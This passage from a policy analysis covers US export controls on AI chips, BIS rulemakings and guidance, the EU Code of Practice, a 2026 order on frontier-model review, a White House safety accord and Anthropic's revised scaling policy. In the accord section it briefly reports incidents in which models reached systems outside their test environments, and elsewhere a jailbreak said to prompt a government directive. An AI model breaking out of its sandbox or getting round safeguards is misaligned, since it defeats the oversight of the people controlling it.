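BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would increasingly build on advanced AI models, so the government needed to know who was developing these models, whether they were reliable and well protected, and whether an adversary could use them to build weapons. Executive Order 13603 had already given the Commerce Department the power to collect information under the act,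 and Executive Order 14110 instructed the department to use that power for AI.

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed that instruction and the source of the proposal's thresholds and main definition. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act or the older delegation. BIS therefore lost its mandate for this rule, but it is less clear that BIS lost its power to ask companies for information.

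The spring 2025 agenda came out months after the revocation but still listed the reporting rule at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*. A company that relied on the agenda would have thought that BIS had only one step left, but the rule may have been listed only because nobody had removed it. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still describes the rule as not finalised, though the entry is based on a copy from November 2024. No final rule appears to have followed.

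### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

BIS had published its other proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (0694-AJ35), on 29 January 2024. It would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service, which rent out basic computing capacity, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have had monitoring and reporting duties, according to the law firm Akin Gump's alert *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

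This proposal had an older basis than the reporting rule. In Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, President Trump directed the Commerce Department to write customer-identification rules because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Executive Order 14110 added the concern that foreign customers might train powerful AI models on those servers. The revocation of that second order therefore undercut the AI part of the proposal but not the original instruction to identify customers.

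The proposal nevertheless seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* records it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's list of agenda highlights does not include it under its own title. The list includes a plan on cloud computing products and services, but that plan belongs to a separate programme on the security of technology supply chains. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule or a notice of withdrawal.

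BIS could still return to the proposal. The idea of checking cloud customers has come back through export law. The National Law Review explains that exporters must now obtain and keep records of the checks that foreign data centres carry out.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, from publication to rescission

BIS took the AI Diffusion Rule further than either proposal, issuing it as an interim final rule on 15 January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, a first control on the weights of advanced models, and new authorisations for trusted data centre operators. The rule placed countries in three tiers. The eighteen countries in the top tier were largely exempt from the limits, most others could receive limited numbers of chips, and countries of concern could receive none.

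The rule took effect in January, but most of its duties applied only from 15 May 2025. Governments and companies reacted well before then. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD argued that it would push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as telling a Senate hearing that the rule had already signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. Smith had a commercial interest in the outcome, and his statement does not show how many customers changed their orders. But a foreign buyer planning a data centre years ahead would plausibly respond to the rule before its compliance date.

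On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department said that it would not enforce the rule, but it was less clear about whether the rule still existed. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, compares two versions of the press release. On the web page, the department said that it had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it said that it had "initiated" one. The department later told GAO that "initiated" was correct, and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until BIS completed the process.

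The next official news was the spring 2025 agenda, which listed the rescission at the final-rule stage and a replacement, the "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide", at the proposed stage. BIS missed its August 2025 target for the replacement.

The agenda gave companies a better indication of the outcome than the press release, which had suggested that the whole rule would go. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, quotes an agenda entry in which BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule. When BIS finally acted in November 2026, it kept some provisions. According to Morrison Foerster, these include a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

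#### Eighteen months in force but unenforced

The rule remained in the regulations between May 2025 and November 2026, but BIS did not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Commerce Department replied that it had only started a process and told the public how it would use its discretion.

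GAO accepted half of this argument in its decision of 12 May 2026. It agreed that the planned rescission was not final, because BIS had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. But BIS's decision not to enforce the existing rule applied to every company the rule covered, and BIS had not presented that decision as a draft or asked for comments. It also changed what companies had to do by suspending licensing and reporting duties. GAO therefore concluded that the non-enforcement decision was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress.

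The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because it was still law and the government has five years to bring a case. A company that shipped chips in June 2025 without a licence the rule required could argue that it had relied on the press release, but a future administration might disagree and bring a case as late as June 2030. Pillsbury also pointed to a separate prohibition that can affect companies dealing in goods they know were exported unlawfully. Ending a rule for the future does not by itself settle how past shipments are treated, and Pillsbury left open how any replacement would treat them.

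The uncertainty also affected older controls. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank that favours stronger controls, argues that dropping enforcement of the Diffusion Rule partially suspended the restrictions on chip sales to Chinese firms. Mondaq's account suggests otherwise, since BIS had announced no change to earlier rules that already required licences for companies with a parent in China. Morrison Foerster offers a possible explanation. The Diffusion Rule had written some of BIS's earlier guidance into regulation, and after May 2025 companies could not tell whether those parts still applied. The older prohibitions probably survived, but BIS had abandoned a rule that stated some of them more clearly.

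### The draft that BIS withdrew in March 2026

On 26 February 2026, OIRA's website showed that BIS had submitted a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The title gave little indication that the rule concerned chips, but Chemical Facility Security News recognised it as the Diffusion rulemaking under a new name. The agenda had listed a proposed rule, but BIS submitted a final one, which could have taken effect without another round of comments.

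Companies learned what was in the draft from the press. Reuters reporters saw a document that set tiers of conditions according to the number of chips in an installation. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, the Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, and *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, from Tom's Hardware, describe the tiers somewhat differently. Tom's Hardware counts in GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip.

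| Size of installation | The Indian Express | Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 chips | A licence might still be necessary, with an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a cluster | Faster approval |
| From 1,000 to 200,000 chips | Assurances between governments for up to 100,000 chips, and possible visits by US officials for up to 200,000 | Authorisation before the licence application, disclosure of how the operator would use the site, and on-site inspections |
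| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in US AI data centres or security guarantees | Assurances between governments and investment in US AI infrastructure |

The difference between "or" and "and" in the last row could be worth billions of dollars to a very large buyer. Tom's Hardware notes that earlier licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required a dollar of investment in the United States for each dollar spent at home, which would double a foreign operator's total outlay. Companies could not check which word was correct because BIS never published the text.

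Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the think tank Institute for Progress, said the draft could help stop chips from reaching China. He also thought the licence requirements were too broad, and that the administration might want them as leverage over allies. Buyers in allied countries therefore had reason to expect that their treatment would depend on negotiations between governments as well as on their own security.

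BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after it appeared on the website. Bloomberg's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the government's notice gave no explanation. In CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, a US official says the text "was always a draft and remains a draft". That was accurate, but BIS had submitted it as a final rule, which usually means an agency is close to publishing. A former official told CNA that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) adds only the dates and the old agenda text, which was about all an outsider could learn from official sources.

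### Early notice and the cost of reversals

Whether to prepare for an announced rule is partly a matter of comparing costs. Preparing early pays if

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the rule takes effect roughly as announced, L is the extra cost of being unprepared if it does, and C is the cost of preparing now. Suppose a cloud provider could build a register of its customers' owners for $2 million, and that building it in a hurry while sales are on hold would cost an extra $10 million. Preparing early would then be worthwhile if p is above 20%. A company needs to be much more confident before it moves a planned data centre to another country, because it may not be able to reverse the decision.

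In these cases, a rule's official stage was a poor guide to whether the government would go through with it. The reporting rule reached the final stage on the agenda after the order behind it had been revoked. The Diffusion Rule was already law when BIS abandoned it, and the February 2026 draft was in final review when it was withdrawn. These rulemakings were few and unusually contested, and a change of president interrupted three of them, so they cannot show how often agenda entries become rules in general. They suggest that companies should ask who in government supports a rule before relying on its place in the process.

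Press reports gave companies about three months' warning of the subject of the rule that did take effect, compared with three days for the official text. In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that officials were drafting the rule, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said that industry might see a draft as soon as September. Even so, Morrison Foerster says that companies had generally expected only some of the changes.

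Following BIS's earlier plans might not have helped anyone anticipate the November rule. The National Law Review gives the rule's number as 0694-AK50. BIS had used 0694-AK43 for its rule of January 2026, so it probably opened the new rulemaking later than that, separately from the Diffusion Rule. According to BIS's own announcement, quoted by WilmerHale, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release, so BIS was not the main author.

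The purpose of the rules has changed less than their form. Morrison Foerster says that, despite reversals, BIS has progressively expanded controls since October 2022 to keep advanced computing from companies headquartered in China. The treatment of allied and neutral countries has changed much more, from tiers to individual deals, then to a draft with investment conditions, and finally to licence requirements for five named countries. A company could reasonably have thought further limits on Chinese customers likely and any particular system of country quotas unlikely.

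Reversals also make later announcements less useful to the government. A company that spent money preparing for the Diffusion Rule in early 2025 has reason to wait next time, and if many do, BIS loses the early preparation that advance notice is supposed to encourage. Interim final rules avoid some of this problem by binding companies at once, but companies then have to work out their duties while the rule is in force, and BIS hears their objections too late to prevent mistakes in the first version.

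Some preparation would have stayed useful as the rules changed. A cloud provider that began recording its foreign customers and their owners in response to the January 2024 proposal would have had much of the information that exporters now request. An operator that chose its sites to fit the Diffusion Rule's country limits, however, would have had to plan again in May 2025, and perhaps again in November 2026 if it had chosen Malaysia or Brazil.

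## Guidance and voluntary commitments where no rule binds

On 13 May 2025, the day it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published new guidance documents on AI chips without a consultation or an effective date. For the next eighteen months, exporters relied on these documents to learn what BIS expected when they sold chips to foreign data centres.

### What guidance can and cannot do

Guidance only interprets existing law. The US Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies may issue and change such interpretations without public comment, and that the interpretations lack the force of law. BIS therefore cannot penalise a company for ignoring guidance, only for breaking the regulation behind it. In the EU, the Court of Justice, not the Commission, has the final say on what the AI Act means.

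Agencies can replace guidance as easily as they issue it. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), one of the May documents, presents the agency's new position as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, which are letters that answer companies' questions about the rules.

Guidance still affects liability, because many export restrictions apply only to a company that has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. As the National Law Review notes, knowledge in the export regulations includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them. Suppose an exporter ships 500 chips to a customer whose only address is a flat. Before May 2025, the exporter could have argued that it didn't see the address as a warning sign. The restriction hasn't changed,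 but that argument is weaker now because investigators can point to a public list of warning signs that includes residential addresses. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed interprets the May documents as preparation for cases based on this kind of knowledge.

Guidance can also reassure companies. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS promised not to take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a restricted Chinese chip solely to test what it can do, even if the test destroys the chip. But such promises hold only until the agency changes its view, as BIS did about the computing that cloud companies rent out.

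### The May 2025 guidance on chips and model training

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven red flags, or warning signs that an exporter must resolve before making a sale. The table groups them by subject and gives the likely reason for each group in the right-hand column, since BIS mostly did not state its reasons.

| Subject | Red flags | Likely concern |
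|---|---|---|
| Buying history | The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or has bought far more since | Someone set up or repurposed the company to get round the controls |
| Address and presence | A residential address, a virtual office, almost no website, no known installation address, or an address like that of a party on a US restriction list | The customer is a front |
| Line of business | The recipient is a freight forwarder, bank or other firm with no need for many AI chips | The chips will move on to someone else |
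| Location and ownership | The purchaser is in a country that requires a licence, or the exporter cannot find out where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters | The sale needs a licence |
| Data centre | The site cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space | The chips are going elsewhere |
| Cloud customers | A provider of rented computing cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | A Chinese company will use the chips remotely |

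BIS also listed checks that exporters should make, mainly on new customers and cloud providers. Exporters should look up when the customer was incorporated, who ultimately owns it and whether its business fits the order. They should ask the data centre to attest in writing that it has the infrastructure for the servers and that the end user is authorised to operate there. BIS recommended visiting the site or hiring an independent auditor to confirm the answers. A cloud provider should attest that it does not give companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to advanced chips for training AI models.

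Many honest companies will raise at least one of these flags. For example, a cloud start-up founded in 2024 cannot have bought chips before October 2022. Its supplier can resolve that flag by checking its ownership, business licence and site. If the start-up cannot say where its own customers are headquartered, that flag is harder for the supplier to resolve, because only the start-up can collect the information.

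#### The 10-megawatt marker

BIS asked exporters to give extra scrutiny to data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, because such sites could have enough capacity to train AI models for companies from countries of concern. The threshold does not trigger a licence requirement.

Ten megawatts would run about 8,000 Nvidia H100s, at the power draw Sastry and colleagues give. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need about five weeks to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A 10-megawatt site is therefore big enough for serious training, although far smaller than the largest clusters.

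The later rule is much stricter, with a limit of roughly 750 H100s, or about one megawatt. An operator with 8,000 H100s could exceed that limit while giving restricted companies less than a tenth of its capacity. Exporters that had looked for problems only at sites of 10 megawatts or more would have missed many of the sites that now matter.

#### Warning signs broader than the restriction

The policy statement describes when a licence may be necessary, and its scope is narrower than that of the red flags. It covers supplying chips to a cloud provider that the exporter knows will train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also covers a change of user for chips that a provider already holds, and help from US persons with such training. In each case, someone must also have "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction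 or military intelligence.

Renting chips to a Chinese retailer to train a shopping assistant would not meet that test, and neither would running a finished model for the retailer. But the guidance treats a provider's inability to rule out Chinese users as a red flag, whatever those users do, and its suggested attestation covers all AI training for restricted companies. A cautious exporter that followed the guidance closely would therefore have turned down business that the stated restriction allowed.

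It is hard to tell from BIS's wording how firmly it meant all this. It said companies "should" take the due-diligence actions, but called its list of best practices "suggestions" that need not replace a firm's existing checks. In *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Reed Smith nevertheless told clients that they "must" conduct heightened due diligence. Strictly, no such duty existed, but the advice was sensible because a company that skipped the checks would have struggled to show that it had not deliberately avoided the facts.

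BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training certain models, even if they broke no export rule. Foreign parties on the list generally cannot receive US-controlled goods without a licence, so a listing could be worse than a fine for a data centre that depends on new Nvidia chips. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares such a listing to a secondary sanction, in which a government penalises foreign parties for dealings outside its jurisdiction.

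Parts of the guidance later became regulation. In May 2025, BIS wrote that a customer's unwillingness to attest "may be a red flag". The National Law Review explains that under the November 2026 rule, an exporter is presumed to have knowledge if a data centre doesn't provide enough information to verify compliance. An exporter that started asking customers to attest in 2025 would already know which ones refuse.

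### Letters that bind one company

BIS can also bind a single company without publishing a rule. Several export regulations allow it to inform a company that a particular product, customer or destination needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect when the company receives it, and the company can no longer argue that it did not know of the risk. BIS may give the notice orally if it confirms it in writing within two working days.

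In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed such a notice, which required a licence for sales of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China. The company warned investors that about $400 million of quarterly sales was at risk. Six weeks later, BIS published general controls on advanced chips. In April 2025 another notice covered the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls, and Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. BIS can also withdraw such restrictions quickly. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip-design software to China by writing to the main suppliers, and it lifted the restriction in early July.

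The public usually learns of these letters only when a listed company has to tell its investors. A competitor that has not received a letter can legally continue the same trade, but it has good reason to suspect that it will receive one too.

On 12 June 2026 the government used a similar method on a developer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Export law can apply inside the country because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

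Like an "is informed" letter, this had one recipient, no published text and immediate effect, though neither Anthropic nor National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it one. The National Law Review article describes it as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government's reason appears to have been a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge which side was right about the risk, because the company had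 an interest in restoring access and the government did not publish its evidence. But other developers could see that they might receive a sudden order even without a general rule, and that a model's training compute would not help them predict one.

### The EU's Code of Practice and its preparatory year

In July 2025, the European Commission released its guidelines on general-purpose models, which include rules for counting compute, and a Code of Practice that independent experts had drafted with input from companies, academics and civil society. The AI Act's duties for these models began the next month, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

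The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk and makes the Act's general duties more specific. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Code, a provider sends its first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days of a death.

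Providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. The Commission said it would focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep to the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The Commission warned that such providers might receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they work.

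The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had more than two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite saying that parts of the Code could slow European AI development and expose trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright part an overreach, so it has to show another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

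Kaplan's complaint has some merit, since a provider that rejects a detail of the Code has to persuade the AI Office that its alternative is adequate. In practice, the office will compare every provider against the Code. But Meta is still bound by the Act, and by declining to sign the Code it gave up a simpler way to prove compliance.

The AI Office said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them implement the rest. That gave companies time to write documentation and test their reporting procedures before the Commission could fine them. But a provider that still had no documentation on 2 August 2026 was in breach on the first day fines were possible.

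The European Commission's *AI Act* page also describes a purely voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, in which companies commit to key duties before those duties become binding. Like the Code's signatories, these companies knew what law was coming and when it would start.

### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

American developers have no such text. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to pre-release testing of their models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent legal standing.

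President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second route, led by the security agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the result that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model meets that definition after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners that receive it next.

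A May draft of the order allowed an access period of up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The White House had already invited executives to the signing when Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly objected, and the president postponed it. The final text shortened the access period but was otherwise nearly identical.

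Developers cannot read the test that determines which models qualify. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that they may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the criteria will not go through public comment. A developer can ask the government, but must reveal the unreleased model to do so.

The White House agreed the framework with leading companies at a meeting on 4 August 2026 and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents based on press reports and people familiar with the discussions. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Developers should submit models nearly ready for launch, and the reviewers will hold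 them in secure environments where even the company's staff may have limited access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be excluded. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

A large developer can learn from this that it should leave about a month in its release schedule for a model with strong hacking skills. A small developer cannot tell whether its model qualifies, and one that publishes open weights may be unable to get the government's approval even if customers start to ask for it.

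#### How voluntary the review is

The order's clause on mandatory licensing denies officials a new licensing power under the section on frontier models, but another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used export law to restrict Anthropic's models. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026) overstates the licensing clause by calling it an explicit prohibition.

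Companies also faced pressure to take part. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models after OpenAI, Google and others had done so. Meta attended the August meeting and accepted the framework. A developer may legally refuse a review, but the government can restrict its exports and is often a potential customer.

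### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, was not among them. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) sets out four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
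- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the concern about hacking to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The president told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirement.

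Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Until they do, one signatory could let an auditor examine training logs for months while another commissions a short review of its policies, and both could claim to have kept the commitment.

The accord could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter warns that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face claims of unfair or deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it is a listed company and has materially misled investors. Such claims would be strongest where the promise is specific, so a company that never hired an external auditor would be more exposed than one that hired an undemanding auditor.

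Companies that did not sign may also be affected, because the signatories wrote that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the four layers. Customers could copy the layers into contracts, and courts could treat them as evidence of reasonable care. The signatories also suggested that turning the measures into law may make sense over time. A developer would therefore be wise to set up the board committee and internal team, which cost little and would be useful under almost any later rule. It has less reason to commit to an expensive audit programme before the standards exist.

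Meta signed this accord after refusing the EU Code. Its executives may have preferred the accord's content, but the two documents also differ in oversight. The AI Office can ask a provider to explain a departure from the Code and can fine it for breaching the Act, whereas no American agency has that role under the accord.

### The case for and against soft instruments

The clearest advantage of guidance and voluntary commitments is speed. The White House had a framework about two months after the June order, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Officials also learn from them. CAISI's staff evaluated unreleased models before any federal law set out how to do so. The EU's drafters could put detailed reporting deadlines in a code, which is easier to revise than a statute. Companies can also choose methods that suit their models instead of following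 instructions that may soon be out of date.

People who work in security are more doubtful about purely voluntary programmes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Diana Kelley of Noma Security says voluntary schemes work only when they create accountability. She cites the disclosure of software flaws, which matured once companies set up reporting channels, agreed timelines and promised not to pursue researchers who followed the rules. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurer Cowbell, doubts that the government has the expertise to oversee frontier models alone and suggests a developer-funded body with regulatory authority.

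Critics disagree about whether the June order is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it gave officials new ways to control developers, as Lennett reports. Both may be right, because developers face no fine for ignoring the framework, which leaves the public with little protection, but officials who apply unpublished criteria to companies that depend on their goodwill have a good deal of informal power.

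Secrecy makes both problems worse. In a post quoted by Nolan, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Keeping the test questions classified is easier to defend, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. That argument does not justify classifying the definition of a covered model or the procedure for reviewing one.

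Guidance and voluntary commitments seem most reliable when backed by a binding duty. Exporters had reason to follow BIS's red flags because it was already illegal to ship items knowing they were for a forbidden use, and providers had reason to follow the EU Code because fines could start a year later. The accord has only the indirect threat of lawsuits and the possibility of later legislation.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

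A company's own safety policy is even less enforceable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. It committed the company to pause training if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The pledge mattered because keeping it would have hurt Anthropic most when its models were advancing fastest.

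In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on disclosure, through a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It had hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness instead. Tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, so it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. And a company probably could not achieve some of the strongest security measures, such as protection against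 the most capable state hackers, on its own.

The argument about competitors is serious, and it applies to any unilateral limit. But Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it made the pledge and already had powerful rivals. The main change since then was that Anthropic had become more likely to have to act on the promise, and doing so had become more expensive. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a comparable exception, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

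This is one company's decision, and Anthropic kept many of its other safeguards. But it had made safety central to its public identity, so its reversal is a reason not to rely on promises that become harder to keep as competition increases. Laws can make such promises somewhat firmer. Under California's SB 53, for instance, large frontier developers can still weaken their safety frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Until they do, the state can hold them to the old text.

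## What cloud and data centre operators must do under the November 2026 US rule

Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced Nvidia chips rented them on a large scale in data centres abroad. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) puts Nvidia purchases by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centres in Malaysia, at over $4.8 billion in two years. Megaspeed has denied sending any of the chips on to China.

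The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS argues that rented computing power could help China and other embargoed countries develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. According to the National Law Review, a Chinese company could get around the ban on buying chips by renting them abroad, having someone divert them through a third country, or designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them. The rule has a separate control for each of these methods.

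### The control on data centres

Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The control also covers related software and technology. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, so a Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese group counts.

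A data centre operator may also need a licence, even if it bought its servers lawfully. BIS treats switching chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same racks. For example, an operator that equipped a site for European customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that this applies to whoever possesses the equipment, including a company that had no part in the original sale. An operator also cannot avoid the control by buying servers made outside the United States. Foreign goods with a small enough share of US parts are usually exempt from the export rules, but BIS does not allow this exemption for advanced chips destined for a restricted use.

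The new control does not cover data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, and that the export regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. A Chinese company's subsidiary could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24, while the same contract in Ireland would require a licence. This difference follows from BIS's use of export law, though it makes little sense if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese companies. BIS's stalled 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have given the government some information about such contracts.

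Section 744.24 applies regardless of the operator's nationality. WilmerHale points out that the section has no exception for data centres that US companies run abroad, so Amazon or Microsoft must count the Chinese customers of its Dublin data centres just as an Irish operator would.

### The limit in hardware

BIS did not convert 12 million TPP into numbers of chips. The National Law Review made its own estimates from the manufacturers' performance figures:

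| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Five racks of GB200s take up little space in a modern data centre, so even a modest contract with a Chinese company can exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. However, that figure counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new one counts chips that restricted companies can use.

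A restricted company just below the limit could still train smaller models or run finished ones for many users. But at 40% utilisation, 757 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the best developers.

The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked data centres, not to a customer's total. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. Spreading one training run across ten separate sites would be slow and difficult, but running trained models at each site would not. BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites itself, but an operator would have trouble knowing whether the customer had done so.

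### Restricted companies behind other customers

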